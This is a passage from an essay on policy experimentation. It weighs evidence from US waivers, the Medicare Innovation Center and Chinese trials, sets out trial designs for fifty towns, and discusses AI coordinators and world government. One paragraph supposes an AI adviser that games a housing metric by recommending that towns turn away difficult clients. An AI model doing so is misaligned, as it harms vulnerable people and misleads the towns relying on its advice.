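Two sets of trials in the United States allow an unusually close comparison between strict and loose evaluation, because both relied on the same law. That law, Section 1115 of the Social Security Act, lets the federal government waive some program rules so that a state can test an alternative. During the 1980s and 1990s, many states used these waivers to change Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then the main cash welfare program. Some required parents to work, and others let them keep more of their benefits when they found a job.

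For many of these waivers, the federal government required states to assign families at random to the old rules or the new ones. Both groups lived in the same state and economy, so a difference between them probably came from the rules. Random assignment deals with a problem in Wang and Yang's trial sites, where a county that got richer during a trial might have done so anyway. However, such a trial cannot show whether the policy would work as well in another state. It also misses families who never apply for welfare because they have heard about the new rules.

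In 1996, Congress replaced the program with fixed grants to the states before many of the evaluations had finished. States could now vary their welfare rules much more freely, and they no longer needed a waiver to do so. This also ended the main federal requirement to evaluate those changes, because waivers had often required a randomized trial.

Medicaid waivers produced weaker evidence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined them in *Medicaid Demonstrations* (2018). About a third of Medicaid's spending went to these trials, but GAO found that states and the federal government did not fully know whether the trials saved money or improved care. States' evaluations often left out important parts of what they were testing.

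Part of the problem, GAO explained, was that the federal government asked for a full final report only after a trial had expired, instead of at the end of each three- to five-year period. A trial the government kept renewing could therefore run for many years without one. Some states took up to seven years from the start of a trial to complete an evaluation, according to KFF Health News' *Evaluations Of Medicaid Experiments By States, CMS Are Weak, GAO Says*. The federal government also failed to publish its own evaluation results promptly, so other states could not use them.

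The welfare and Medicaid trials differed in more than their evaluations. Randomly assigning families to a new benefit rule is easier than randomly assigning patients when a state reorganizes its whole health system. But a health program can still publish its reports on time, and the centre could have asked for better evidence under the powers it already had.

### The Medicare and Medicaid Innovation Center

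Congress gave the centre a more direct role in 2010, when it created the Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation. The Center tests new ways to deliver and pay for health care, mostly in Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people. It receives about $10 billion per decade and must evaluate each trial, or "model". The health secretary can extend a model nationwide if it improves care without raising spending, or lowers spending without making care worse. Medicare's chief actuary must also certify that the extension would not increase spending.

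The Congressional Budget Office (2023), which estimates the cost of federal laws, reviewed 49 models that began between 2011 and 2020. Six produced statistically significant savings, and officials certified four for expansion.

| Model certified for expansion | What it changed | Estimated early savings |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneer Accountable Care Organization | Groups of providers shared savings and losses with the government | $0.3 billion in two years |
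| Diabetes Prevention Program | People at high risk received coaching on diet and exercise | $0.01 billion in three years |
| Home Health Value-Based Purchasing | Payments to home care agencies depended on performance | $0.9 billion in five years |
| Ambulance prior authorization | Ambulance firms sought approval before repeated non-emergency trips | $1.1 billion in five years |

Some of these successes could have been luck. If none of the 49 models had affected spending, about one would still have shown significant savings at the usual 5% threshold. The diabetes program looked successful when officials certified it, but a later evaluation found no evidence that the expanded version saved money. The benefits seen in trials of many Chinese policies did not carry over either.

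CBO estimated that the Innovation Center increased federal spending by $5.4 billion in its first decade. The center spent $7.9 billion running its models, which reduced spending on care by $2.6 billion. (The figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.) CBO's 2010 method would have predicted a net saving of $2.8 billion.

The forecasts for the next decade changed even more. The old method implied savings of $77.5 billion between 2021 and 2030, but CBO now expects a net cost of $1.3 billion. The main reason is that the Innovation Center has found and expanded successful models much more slowly than CBO had assumed. For 2024 to 2033, CBO expects a net cost of less than $50 million, which is close to breaking even.

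These figures are not enough to judge whether the trials were worthwhile, because CBO did not estimate their effect on the quality of care. It also left out possible savings from Medicare's permanent program for provider groups, a program whose design drew on the Innovation Center's trials. White (2023), in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, cited CBO's finding that this program had produced small net savings in its early years. The estimate also does not count the nationwide mistakes that Medicare avoided by testing a model first. Preventing such mistakes can make a trial program useful even if most of its trials lose money.

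### Do governments use their own results?

The Innovation Center's rules tie expansion to evidence. Most governments have no such rule, and the 30 American cities that tested letters and emails were hardly more likely to adopt a change when the evidence for it was convincing. They may have been more likely to adopt changes with larger effects. Collins reports in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that the cities adopted 38% of the changes with effects in the top third and 17% of those in the bottom third, but the difference was not statistically significant.

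DellaVigna and colleagues found that cities rarely kept messages they had created for a trial, even when the messages were electronic and cost almost nothing to send. This suggests that the cause was inertia in the organization rather than the cost of printing and postage. The researchers and practitioners they surveyed overestimated how far cities would follow the evidence, so a coordinator that asked experts whether its units were learning might get too optimistic an answer.

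Officials may use evidence more if they understand it better. Wang and Yang cite an experiment by Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, in which training in causal inference made policymakers more interested in causal evidence and more responsive to it. In China, where the centre mistook local windfalls for signs of a good policy, such training might be more useful than more trials.

### Which differences affected learning?

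| | Who chose the sites? | Who measured the results? | What did failure cost? | Did variety survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's trials | Ministries and provinces, with some volunteers | The centre, using results that local leaders could influence | No gain in promotion prospects | Successful policies became national |
| Welfare waivers | States applied | Mostly outside researchers | Unclear | Yes, and it grew after 1996 |
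| Medicaid waivers | States applied | Mostly the states | Little, if no full evaluation appeared | Yes |
| Innovation Center | The center, on terms that varied by model | Usually independent evaluators | No national expansion | Mostly, since few models expanded |
| City trials | Cities and behavioral scientists | Behavioral scientists | No known penalty | Cities mostly kept their old practices |

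These programs differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one feature. Comparisons within a program are more reliable, and the best evidence from them concerns the choice of sites. Chinese trials with less representative sites were more likely to lead to national policies, and the policies then worked less well in places unlike the sites. The incentives of the people choosing the sites mattered more than who those people were. Ambitious leaders were overrepresented among volunteers, and ministers favored provinces where they had worked.

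Better measurement clearly produced better evidence, as the two kinds of waiver show. Its effect on decisions is less certain. The cities had randomized trials and mostly ignored them, and Congress changed welfare before many results were available. The Innovation Center comes closest to linking evidence to decisions, because it cannot expand a model without the actuary's approval. But that rule did not prevent the mistake over the diabetes program.

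There is little direct evidence on punishing failure, because none of these studies compared officials who faced a penalty for a failed trial with officials who did not. The Chinese results show that rewarding only success can distort a trial. Leaders with more to gain spent more on their trials, and the centre mistook some of the resulting improvement for an effect of the policy. A penalty for failure would probably have made this distortion worse.

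Keeping some variety after a trial makes it possible to find mistakes later. This is harder once a policy has gone national, as in China. The diabetes program was easier to recheck because only 4,848 people had joined the expanded version by 2021, leaving many similar people outside it.

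## How could a coordinator protect variety and still learn from it?

To learn from differences, a coordinator needs enough units on each policy to tell whether good results came from the policy or from chance. With a fixed number of units, every extra policy leaves fewer units to test each, so any design has to balance the number of policies against the reliability of the results.

### How many policies can fifty towns test?

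Suppose fifty towns measure the share of formerly homeless clients who are still housed a year later. Among towns with the same policy, results have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two-thirds of towns fall within 10 points of the average. If 25 towns use one policy and 25 use another, each policy's average has a typical error of 10 ÷ √25, or 2 points. The difference between the two averages has a typical error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points.

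Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and want at least an 80% chance of detecting one that does. To meet both standards, the true difference must be at least about 2.8 times the typical error in estimating it. With 25 towns on each policy, that minimum is 7.9 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations. With five policies and ten towns on each, it is 12.5 points, or 1.25 standard deviations. Researchers would then have about a 40% chance of missing a policy that housed 10 more clients in every hundred.

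The table adds the chance that at least one policy works, if each has a 30% chance independently of the others.

| Policies tried | Towns on each | Difference the trial can reliably detect | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 7.9 points | 51% |
| 5 | 10 | 12.5 points | 83% |
| 10 | 5 | 17.7 points | 97% |

Five policies also make ten pairs to compare, so a false alarm is more likely. The simplest correction divides the 5% risk among the ten pairs, which raises the 12.5 points to about 16.

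Measuring for longer recovers some precision. If towns differed only through yearly luck, averaging four years of results would halve the 12.5 points to 6.3. But some differences last, because rents are always higher in some towns. If lasting differences account for half the variance, averaging four years of results lowers the figure only to 9.9 points. Comparing each town with its own record over the four years before the trial removes the lasting differences and lowers the figure to 6.3.

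Pooling similar policies helps too. If three of the five policies use flats and two use shelters, the coordinator can compare thirty towns with twenty and detect a difference of 8.1 points. This compares flats with shelters in general rather than the individual policies, and it can mislead if flats work only in combination with something else, such as visiting support workers.

A coordinator could also test policies in stages, starting with five and then trying the best two in 25 towns each. Luck probably explains some of their early lead, so the coordinator should judge them only on the later results.

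### Freedom in return for information

Dorf and Sabel's *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (1998) proposes a bargain between local units and a centre. Units choose their own methods and, within broad national objectives, their own goals. In return, they report what they do and accept measures that allow comparison with similar units. National agencies use the reports to set performance standards based on the best current practice. Courts check that the agencies are gathering and spreading this information, so judges don't have to assess every policy themselves.

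In each locality, a council of officials sets goals and hires public agencies, charities or firms for a fixed period. It then reviews both the results and the goals. Residents take part because they know things that officials don't. For example, bus passengers are likely to notice before the operator does that moving a stop would reduce the risk of crime.

The bargain makes experiments easy to start because opponents cannot easily block one by raising hypothetical harms, though they can demand improvement once a similar government is doing better. Dorf and Sabel cite partial examples, including community policing in Chicago and the regulation of nuclear power plants, but they acknowledge that the local council they describe was "nowhere fully established".

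Dorf and Sabel also raise objections to their own plan. Local elites might capture it, or units making small improvements might settle on an approach that no small change improves, even though a very different one would work better. They reply that units may choose radically different approaches. For example, one could build welfare services around each family's needs, while another offered little beyond basic training and help finding a job. Inequality might also keep local experiments from producing fundamental change, and Dorf and Sabel admit that their answer to this worry is "no more than a credo".

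The biggest problem for a coordinator that wants to keep variety is that regular comparison with the best current practice pushes everyone towards that practice. A town whose policy needs three years to work would have to defend it each year against towns with better figures. Dorf and Sabel would let the town continue if it gave good reasons, so whether the policy survived would depend on how patient the reviewers were.

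### Several centres with overlapping authority

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation water. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) summarizes her work as showing that several partly independent centres with overlapping authority can govern a complex system. In this arrangement, called polycentric governance, local units keep their own knowledge and monitor their own affairs, while higher levels set standards, redistribute resources and help settle conflicts.

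For the fifty towns, this might mean that a region, a national agency and a network of cities each pay for trials. If one funder turned down a town's unpopular idea, the town could try another. This guards against a single coordinator backing the wrong policy and leaving the alternatives without funding.

However, several centres may all make the same choices, especially if one AI model advises them. They may also collect figures that nobody can compare. Ostrom's evidence mostly concerns cooperation, and a village can share its water fairly for generations without learning whether another rule would work better. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) adapts Ostrom's principles to organizations that include AI agents, and *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a polycentric structure for governing AI itself. Both are conceptual, so they provide no evidence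 that the centres would preserve different policies.

### A planner that only removes options

*Asymptotically Efficient Distributed Experimentation* (Lobel, Mani and Reed, 2025) analyzes a planner that sees everyone's results but can only permanently withdraw options, not tell agents which of the remaining ones to use. Each agent sees only its own results and always chooses the option that has worked best for it.

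Left alone, an agent tries each option for a while and then settles permanently on one that may not be the best. If there is only one agent, the planner should not remove any options, because the risk of removing the best one outweighs the benefit of more exploration. With many agents, some end up with different options by chance, and the planner can combine their records.

The planner calculates a confidence range for each option, which narrows as results come in. It withdraws an option once the top of its range is no higher than the bottom of another option's range. Suppose the ranges are 55–65% of clients housed for policy A, 45–60% for B and 40–52% for C. The planner withdraws C, because the top of its range is below the bottom of A's, but keeps B, whose range overlaps with A's. Towns that were using C must then choose between A and B, which produces more evidence about both.

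Lobel and colleagues measure success by regret, the total shortfall compared with everyone using the best option from the start. Without a planner, regret grows in proportion to time, because some agents stay on inferior options forever. With *J* options, *I* agents and a period of length *T*, the removal rule limits regret to the order of *J* log(*IT*). Even a planner that controlled every agent could not make regret grow more slowly. The proof requires at least 12 log *T* agents and options that all differ in value. If the inferior options are equally good, the number of agents needed also rises with the number of options.

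If all the variation in the example were yearly luck, fifty towns would satisfy the 12 log *T* condition for up to 64 years. But the theorem describes how fast regret grows over a long period, and the rule requires a lot of evidence before a policy is withdrawn. If ten towns stayed on each of five policies, it would take roughly ten years to withdraw one that was 10 points worse than the best.

The model also assumes that an option works equally well everywhere and never changes. The rule eventually leaves everyone on the same option, so the planner eliminates the variety it learns from. A coordinator could adapt the rule by making policies compete only with others of the same kind and by allowing withdrawn policies to return. The proof does not cover either change.

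### Which decisions should stay local?

Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, study a company with two divisions. Each division's decision should suit local conditions that only its manager knows, but also fit the other division's decision. Either the managers report to headquarters, which decides for both, or they talk to each other and then decide for themselves.

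Managers who favor their own division will overstate how unusual their local conditions are if they expect headquarters to impose a compromise. This exaggeration grows as coordination becomes more important, whereas managers who talk directly to each other become more honest, because a mismatch would hurt them both.

Divisions should therefore make their own decisions when they have little need to coordinate. They should also do so, however great that need, if each manager gives less than about 61% (17/28) of the weight to their own division's results and the rest to the other's. Centralizing decisions at headquarters works better only when coordination matters a lot and managers strongly favor their own division. Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical test of these predictions. They mention General Motors, where in 1923 Alfred Sloan set up a committee that let engineers from different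 divisions exchange ideas without reducing the division managers' authority.

Mayors care mostly about their own towns, so on this reasoning the centre should decide matters where a mismatch between towns would do a lot of damage, such as how to count homeless people who move between them. The choice between shelters and flats needs much less coordination, so it should usually stay local. The model leaves out experiments, which also need coordination, because fifty towns that all pick the same promising policy learn little. That gives the centre a reason to influence which policies the towns try, but not how each town runs its policy.

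### A design for fifty towns

The rules below draw on these proposals and on how earlier trials failed. Nobody has tested the rules together, and most of the evidence comes from settings unlike a group of towns.

| Rule | Failure it answers | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum protections everywhere | A policy harms people who have no power to stop it | Excludes some policies that might have worked | Courts use such minimums; their effect on policy trials is an inference |
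| Common outcome measures | Nobody can compare the results | Towns neglect whatever the measures leave out | States learned from comparable figures on children's health insurance |
| Sites chosen by lot | Trials run where success is likeliest | Some towns get a policy they like less | Tested on families under welfare waivers; an inference for whole towns |
| Three years without copying | Early luck spreads one policy everywhere | Towns with poor policies keep them for longer | Simulations and experiments with people, with mixed results |
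| Advice as several options with local results | Every town copies the leader | More work for officials, some of whom will choose badly | A simulation of firms |
| An independent evaluator | Local leaders or the coordinator distort the results | Money and delay | Welfare trials produced good evidence, but officials did not always use it |
| Ten towns kept off the leading policy | Nobody notices when the leading policy stops working | Some residents live under a policy that looks worse | Simulations only |

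A coordinator could set minimum protections that every town must meet. Dorf and Sabel find a model in *Miranda v. Arizona*, in which the US Supreme Court set minimum protections for criminal suspects. Jurisdictions could look for different ways to protect the same rights, as long as they met the minimum. For the towns, the minimum might include shelter in freezing weather, a right to appeal and a ban on experiments with election rules. The list should be short, because each new requirement leaves less room for policies to differ.

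Before the lottery, each town could rule out any policy it would refuse to run. The lottery would then assign it one of the others, and the evaluator would compare two policies only among towns that had accepted both. Comparing fewer towns reduces precision. If only thirty of the fifty towns accepted both policies in a two-policy trial, the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect would rise from 7.9 to 10.2 points. The result also might not apply to towns that refused either policy.

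To counter free-riding, *Human-in-the-loop Learning Through Decentralized Communication Mechanisms* (2025) proposes restricting the information people share, so that they have to explore for themselves. Pressure to match peers can also reduce variety, even without central orders. In *Conformity*, Khodzhimatov, Leitner and Wall (2025) simulated managers who wanted to match their peers. Under some communication networks, the units grew more alike as the centre gave up control.

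A long ban on copying could also weaken towns' motive to experiment, which matters most if they volunteer for trials. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, show that the prospect of later experiments by others can encourage people to experiment sooner, because their own early results bring forward the time when others produce more information. The ban should not cover warnings of serious harm, which every town should get at once. Three years may also be too short for a policy that starts slowly, so the coordinator should set the length of each ban according to how long the policy needs.

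When the ban ends, the coordinator's advice would show each town several options, with results from similar towns. This should help protect variety, since firms in a simulation stayed more varied when they chose from a catalogue than when they copied the best performer. For example, a town might learn that flats with visiting support housed 62% of clients in four similar towns, while shelters with staff on site housed 57% in six. The advice should add that a 5-point gap between so few towns could easily be chance, which a league table would leave out while ranking flats first.

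An outside evaluator would choose the measures and set the publication date before the trial, and would publish the failures too. It could also interview a random sample of clients, including people the programs had turned away, to check whether towns were improving their figures by choosing easier cases. It should not report to the coordinator, because the coordinator would then be judging its own advice.

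Suppose forty towns adopt the leading policy and ten stay on alternatives as a reserve. In a single year, the evaluator could reliably detect a difference of 9.9 points or more. With four years of results and four years of earlier records, it could detect a difference of about 5 points. If each town serves 200 people, and the alternatives house 55% of them when the leading policy would house 60%, the reserve leaves 100 more people without a home each year. Halving the reserve to five towns would reduce that number to 50, but the smallest difference the evaluator could reliably detect in one year would rise to 13.2 points. Keeping a reserve as insurance therefore does substantial harm, and the reserve would be slow to reveal a small decline.

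### What an AI coordinator adds and what it worsens

An AI coordinator could read every town's rules and records, notice when two differently worded laws set the same policy, and suggest how to adapt a program to a town's rents or staffing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that such abilities weaken the economist Friedrich Hayek's classic case for leaving decisions to local people, which was that no central planner could gather the knowledge scattered among them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to turn more of that knowledge into data that a headquarters can use, and to increase greatly how much it can process. Their model predicts larger firms and less freedom for local managers, although they also discuss conditions that would still favor decentralization.

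The same model suggests a long-term danger. A café manager who owns the shop and its ovens has a strong reason to learn what the neighborhood likes, because that knowledge would still earn money if the franchise deal fell through. If the franchise owns everything, the manager has less to gain from learning. Similarly, an AI coordinator could make good use of what towns already know while giving them less reason to learn anything new.

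Tailored advice also gives towns a reason to exaggerate how unusual they are, as managers do in Alonso and colleagues' model. The coordinator could check some claims against records, but not those that rest on local judgment.

When towns all get advice from one source, similar towns tend to get the same recommendation, and a mistake in it reaches all of them. When the evidence doesn't clearly favor either of two options, the coordinator could randomly choose which one to list first for each town, and tell the towns it was doing so. Towns would still decide for themselves, but if the order swayed some of them, similar towns would adopt different policies and the evaluator could compare the results. Asking each town for a plan before it sees the AI's advice might also help, though AI agents that wrote alone first did not reliably produce more varied proposals. Using a mix of AI models would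 probably add more variety.

Relying on one measure is also riskier when the adviser is capable. If the AI searches for whatever raises the share of clients housed, it may find that turning away difficult clients does so, and recommend that to fifty towns at once. A separate evaluator using measures the adviser does not optimize would make this easier to catch.

### Can a coordinator test policies by simulation?

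Simulation would spare towns some failed trials, but only if it represents the important parts of the problem. Fernández Salguero tested a planning program in an artificial economy with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The program used demand data with an average error of about 3% to calculate what each sector had to produce. Fernández Salguero compared it with a simulated market, in which firms responded to prices, and with a version of that market with more protection against shocks.

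The test combined eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality and pollution, into one score. In the five worlds held back for the final test, the planner's average loss was 0.110, compared with 0.313 for the ordinary market and 0.270 for the protected market. The planner also had the lowest average loss in all ten other worlds.

Fernández Salguero does not treat this as evidence that planning works better, because the set-up favored the planner. Only the planner used the table showing which sectors supply one another. In a typical world, 41% of sectors had no firm assigned to them, and firms could not move into those sectors. The program also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, so no test could reveal any.

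The test also gave neither the planner nor the firms a way to discover a new product or method, because innovation appeared only as a penalty in the score. The planner was a single algorithm with no regional planners under it, although the paper's title refers to polycentric planning. The test therefore shows nothing about whether a planner would keep regions different or learn from their differences.

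The results also illustrate the risk of screening policies by simulation. If one side wins in every simulated world, it may be because all the worlds share an assumption. A coordinator could use a simulation to rule out a policy that would clearly run out of money, but it should still run some real trials of policies the simulation rates poorly, especially unfamiliar ones.

### Is it fair to keep people on a policy that looks worse?

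Assigning policies at random is easiest to defend when nobody knows which is better, because no resident is then knowingly given the worse one. Random assignment becomes harder to justify as evidence builds up, so the evaluator should announce before the trial what evidence would end it early.

Lobel and colleagues illustrate the problem with the federal Right to Try law. Doctors who prescribe unapproved drugs under it must choose what they expect to be best for each patient, so they cannot experiment for the benefit of future patients. A planner that only removes drugs respects this duty, because each doctor still chooses the drug that looks best of those that remain.

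But only the planner sees all the doctors' results. A patient could receive a drug that the planner already considers probably worse, because the evidence is not yet strong enough to remove it. The ethical problem is now withholding information rather than assigning treatments. *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit?* (2024) calls it "essential" that whoever directs such exploration does not reveal everything they know. A company may find that acceptable, but a government owes its citizens an explanation of what it is doing to them. A published schedule for releasing the results would be a reasonable compromise, since everyone would know that the results existed, who held them and when they would come out.

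Consent is also difficult because a mayor who agrees to a trial does not speak for every homeless person in the town. Moving elsewhere is a poor safeguard for people with little money. A better one would let individuals ask for another program while the evaluator still counts them in the town where they first sought help. If a fifth of clients under one policy switched to the other, the measured difference would shrink by a fifth, and the smallest true difference that a trial with 25 towns on each policy could reliably detect would rise from 7.9 to 9.9 points. That loss of precision seems worth accepting to help people who would otherwise have no practical way to change programs.

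The lottery has an ethical advantage as well as a statistical one, because it stops an elected coordinator from placing the riskiest trials in towns whose votes it doesn't need. Part of any compensation should go to the residents, for example as extra help with rent, because a grant to the town hall may never reach the people who bear the risk.

The reserve is the hardest part to justify, because by then the coordinator has evidence that the alternatives are worse. Assigning towns to the reserve at random would give the cleanest comparison, but it would impose a policy that the coordinator would not recommend. The coordinator should therefore rely on volunteers. Some towns will prefer an alternative for their own reasons, such as valuing shared housing, and they can provide variety without coercion. The comparison will be weaker because volunteers differ from other towns. If too few towns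 volunteer, the coordinator should accept a smaller reserve and run short new trials when new doubts arise about the leading policy.

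## Would variety last under a permanent worldwide coordinator?

A coordinator over fifty towns has outsiders to check it. Other countries try other policies, and residents who dislike the results can vote out the government or move abroad. A permanent worldwide coordinator would have no outsiders to check it, so variety would last only as long as the coordinator and the people under it kept it going.

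A permanent worldwide coordinator might arise suddenly or slowly. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from Forethought, an institute that studies how society might handle very advanced AI, describes the sudden route. The first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, might use it to improve AI so fast that no government could resist the project. Whoever controlled the project would then in effect govern the world. Forethought thinks this is worth planning for because nobody knows how fast AI would progress or how concentrated that progress would be.

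In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson describes how many decisions have moved over the centuries from local to national and then to global bodies. He also says that policymakers in different countries have become reluctant to stray far from a shared view on subjects such as pandemics, medicine and nuclear power.

### Life without an outside

A worldwide coordinator could compare regions with one another, but since every region would be under it, those comparisons couldn't show what difference the coordinator itself made. Suppose fifty towns took advice from one AI system and their results stopped improving. Researchers could compare them with towns in a country without the system to help judge whether the advice was to blame. Without such a country, they would have only records from before the system began, which would become less useful as conditions changed.

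A permanent worldwide coordinator would also apply a mistaken measure of success everywhere. Hanson invented futarchy, a form of government that sets a measure of success and lets betting markets pick the policies most likely to raise it. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries about a world futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself and please its residents. It might do both very well and keep rivals from emerging, while its contented population shrank towards extinction. A clumsier government with the same goal would probably do less harm, because it would be worse at stopping people from trying something else.

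Today, someone who thinks their whole country has gone wrong can sometimes emigrate. Under a worldwide coordinator, people could still move between communities, but every destination would be under the same authority.

### Policies, cultures and values

A world could keep variety in policy while losing variety in culture and values. Fifty governments might run fifty different housing programs for people who all raise their children the same way and want the same things from life. The evidence from American states, Chinese trials and groups of AI agents is almost all about policies, so we can learn little from it about cultures or ultimate values, meaning what people care about for its own sake.

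Hanson argues in *Cultural Variety Is Crazy Hard To Fix* that cultures are much harder to learn from than technologies or laws. When people change a technology or a law, they can often see what stayed fixed, tell cause from effect and work out which change produced which result. A town can try a rent subsidy for three years, but that is too short a time to find out how a new way of raising children turns out.

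Trials also can't settle disagreements about ultimate values, because people use those values to decide what counts as success. A trial can show which program houses more people, but not whether housing them matters more than their privacy. The MAP-Elites algorithm has the same limit, because someone has to choose how it scores solutions before it runs.

### Many ways of life under one set of rules

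John Stuart Mill made the classic case for variety in ways of life in *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths, so there should be "different experiments of living" as well as different opinions, as long as they don't injure others. These experiments let people judge a way of life by how it works in practice. But Mill considered diversity a good only until people became much better at recognizing all sides of the truth. A coordinator with very capable AI might decide that this condition had been met.

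In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) turned a similar idea into a political structure. His utopia is a framework in which people can form, join and leave many communities, each with its own rules. The framework protects everyone's rights, but a community may be as strict as its members accept. *The Essential Robert Nozick* (Essential Scholars, 2023) explains that Nozick thought it extremely unlikely that anyone could design an ideal society, even if one ideal pattern existed.

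Nozick therefore preferred what he called filter devices to design devices. A design device builds one society from a blueprint, while a filter device starts with many and discards those that fail. In his framework, people do much of the filtering by leaving communities they dislike. This process resembles a quality-diversity search in which residents each score communities by their own standards.

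The filter works only if people know what other communities they could join. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 79* points out that parents may hide other communities from their children for fear the children will leave. The framework therefore needs institutions that protect access to information as well as freedom of movement, and those institutions need some power over every community.

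The philosopher William MacAskill offers a more recent version of the hopeful position. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as an intermediate stage at which society is on course for one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. MacAskill contrasts seeking viatopia with aiming at one ideal society, which has a bad record, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. He compares viatopia to high ground that lost travelers should reach before deciding where to go.

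MacAskill's provisional list in *Viatopia* of what viatopia might need includes very little risk of catastrophe, a wide range of futures still open, and debates in which better arguments win over time. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) also mentions room for many moral points of view to flourish. But the list in *Viatopia* also calls for enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. A coordinator would have to make the rules for changing course durable without making the course itself permanent, and *Viatopia* does not yet explain how.

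### How many people should hold power?

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate how much variety in values a good future needs. It counts "powerholders", the people who together shape the future, and assumes that any two of them differ as much as two randomly chosen people alive today.

The first model contains three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with diverse flourishing beings, which is the correct goal in the model. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched. "Easygoers" care mainly about a good life in our own galaxy. After an auction of space resources, the easygoers hold the nearby ones, while bodhisattvas and rivals split the distant ones cheaply. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future achieves *B* ÷ (*B* + *R*) of its possible value.

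Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, one in 10,000 is a rival, and a future with neither is worth nothing. The table shows the model's results for groups of different sizes.

| Powerholders | Chance of at least one bodhisattva or rival | Expected share of possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |

Beyond that point, adding people makes the result more predictable but does not raise the average. The true rates are very uncertain, and Forethought's range for bodhisattvas runs from one person in four to one in a million. If rivals are about as rare as bodhisattvas, each tenfold increase in powerholders adds about the same expected value until there are about 100,000 to a million of them, and then the gains level off.

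A second model leads to a similar conclusion for a different reason. Suppose everyone cares most about a private project but also cares a little about some shared good, and values a unit spent on the shared good at a fraction *m* of a unit spent on the private project. If everyone agrees to contribute one unit, each person gives up one unit of private spending and gets back value equal to *m* times the number of people. If *m* is one thousandth, the deal needs at least 1,000 people for each to break even. Forethought guesses that *m* lies between one millionth and 1, with each tenfold step equally likely, so 1,000 powerholders would have a 50% chance of being enough and a million would always be enough.

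Powerholders may also think better when equals challenge them, whereas a lone dictator may hear only from flatterers. Forethought expects most of the benefit of being challenged to come from having 10 to 100 powerholders instead of one. A group might need up to 10,000 people before it includes someone who champions a rare but important moral idea. But a larger group is also more likely to include a "destroyer" who would ruin everything if able to. When Forethought adds destroyers to the first model, having more powerholders helps only up to about 10,000.

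The models suggest that the optimal number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million. Forethought warns that these estimates depend heavily on guesses, and suspects that the true optimum is higher. The models also leave out fairness, which is a strong reason for sharing power more widely. Small ruling groups are probably worse than the models imply, because people who seize power together tend to be alike.

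The first two models depend on trade. A rare bodhisattva matters because they can buy distant resources that others don't want. If a million people voted on one plan for the whole universe, the bodhisattva would lose. A worldwide coordinator could therefore consult everybody and still lose most of the benefit, unless minorities could keep a share of resources to use in their own way. The models also concern only values, so they do not show how many housing policies or cultures a world should have.

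### Hanson's case for insulated cultures

Hanson thinks the world has already lost far too much cultural variety. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national cultures, and then to a single culture shared by the world's elites. Selection among cultures has also weakened, because health, wealth and peace mean that cultures rarely die. Activists keep changing cultures for reasons that have little to do with cultural survival. Hanson concludes that modern culture is drifting into habits that will undermine it, such as having few children.

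Hanson is talking about deep features of culture, such as attitudes to family, war, death and democracy, not about food or clothes. People can seldom change these features alone, and some may work only as part of a package, so they form a cultural version of a rugged landscape. Hanson argues that the world needs many new groups to explore it, each trying out a whole package for generations and insular enough that their children stay. He thinks most present-day experimental communities are far too open for this.

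In *Pay Pariah Cults?*, Hanson suggests paying people to create or join viable cultures that differ from the dominant one, and paying more for deeper differences. *Authorized Heretics* proposes that a society strictly enforce its norms on its members but help any group that seriously wants to break away. To qualify, a group would need enough independent people, enough insularity to give the new culture a chance, and a willingness to stick with it for a while.

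*Paradox of diversity* reports research suggesting that a society's culture becomes less complex when its members have too little or too much contact with others, since heavy contact can reduce diversity by making people conform. This gives some support to the worry about connection, and it fits the simulations in which groups on rugged problems did better with slower communication. Neither result shows how isolated a real community should be.

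Hanson's forecast is more doubtful. He expects falling populations to halt innovation and bring down today's civilization, and insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to replace it. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a largely sympathetic essay, calls the step from fewer people to less innovation the weakest part of the argument. It cites the cultural evolution scholars Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who think formal education and specialized institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. AI that does research could reduce that dependence further.

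Selection among cultures is also open to a moral objection. Hanson calls a culture adaptive if it survives and spreads, roughly as in biology. A culture could do that by conquering its neighbors or denying girls an education. His scheme might reward deviance that founded a lasting new culture, and his own examples of such deviance include military aggression and adults seducing teenagers. He acknowledges that most people regard the norms against these as settled moral truths. Stronger selection would also mean letting more communities fail, and the people in them would suffer.

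A coordinator could answer part of this objection by setting minimum protections, like those in the rules for fifty towns. It could support communities with unusual schools, property rules or religious lives but refuse to support any that practiced slavery. Hanson would probably reply that people in every age have been sure of their own norms. That is true, but that doesn't make every norm equally uncertain.

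### Walls that protect and walls that trap

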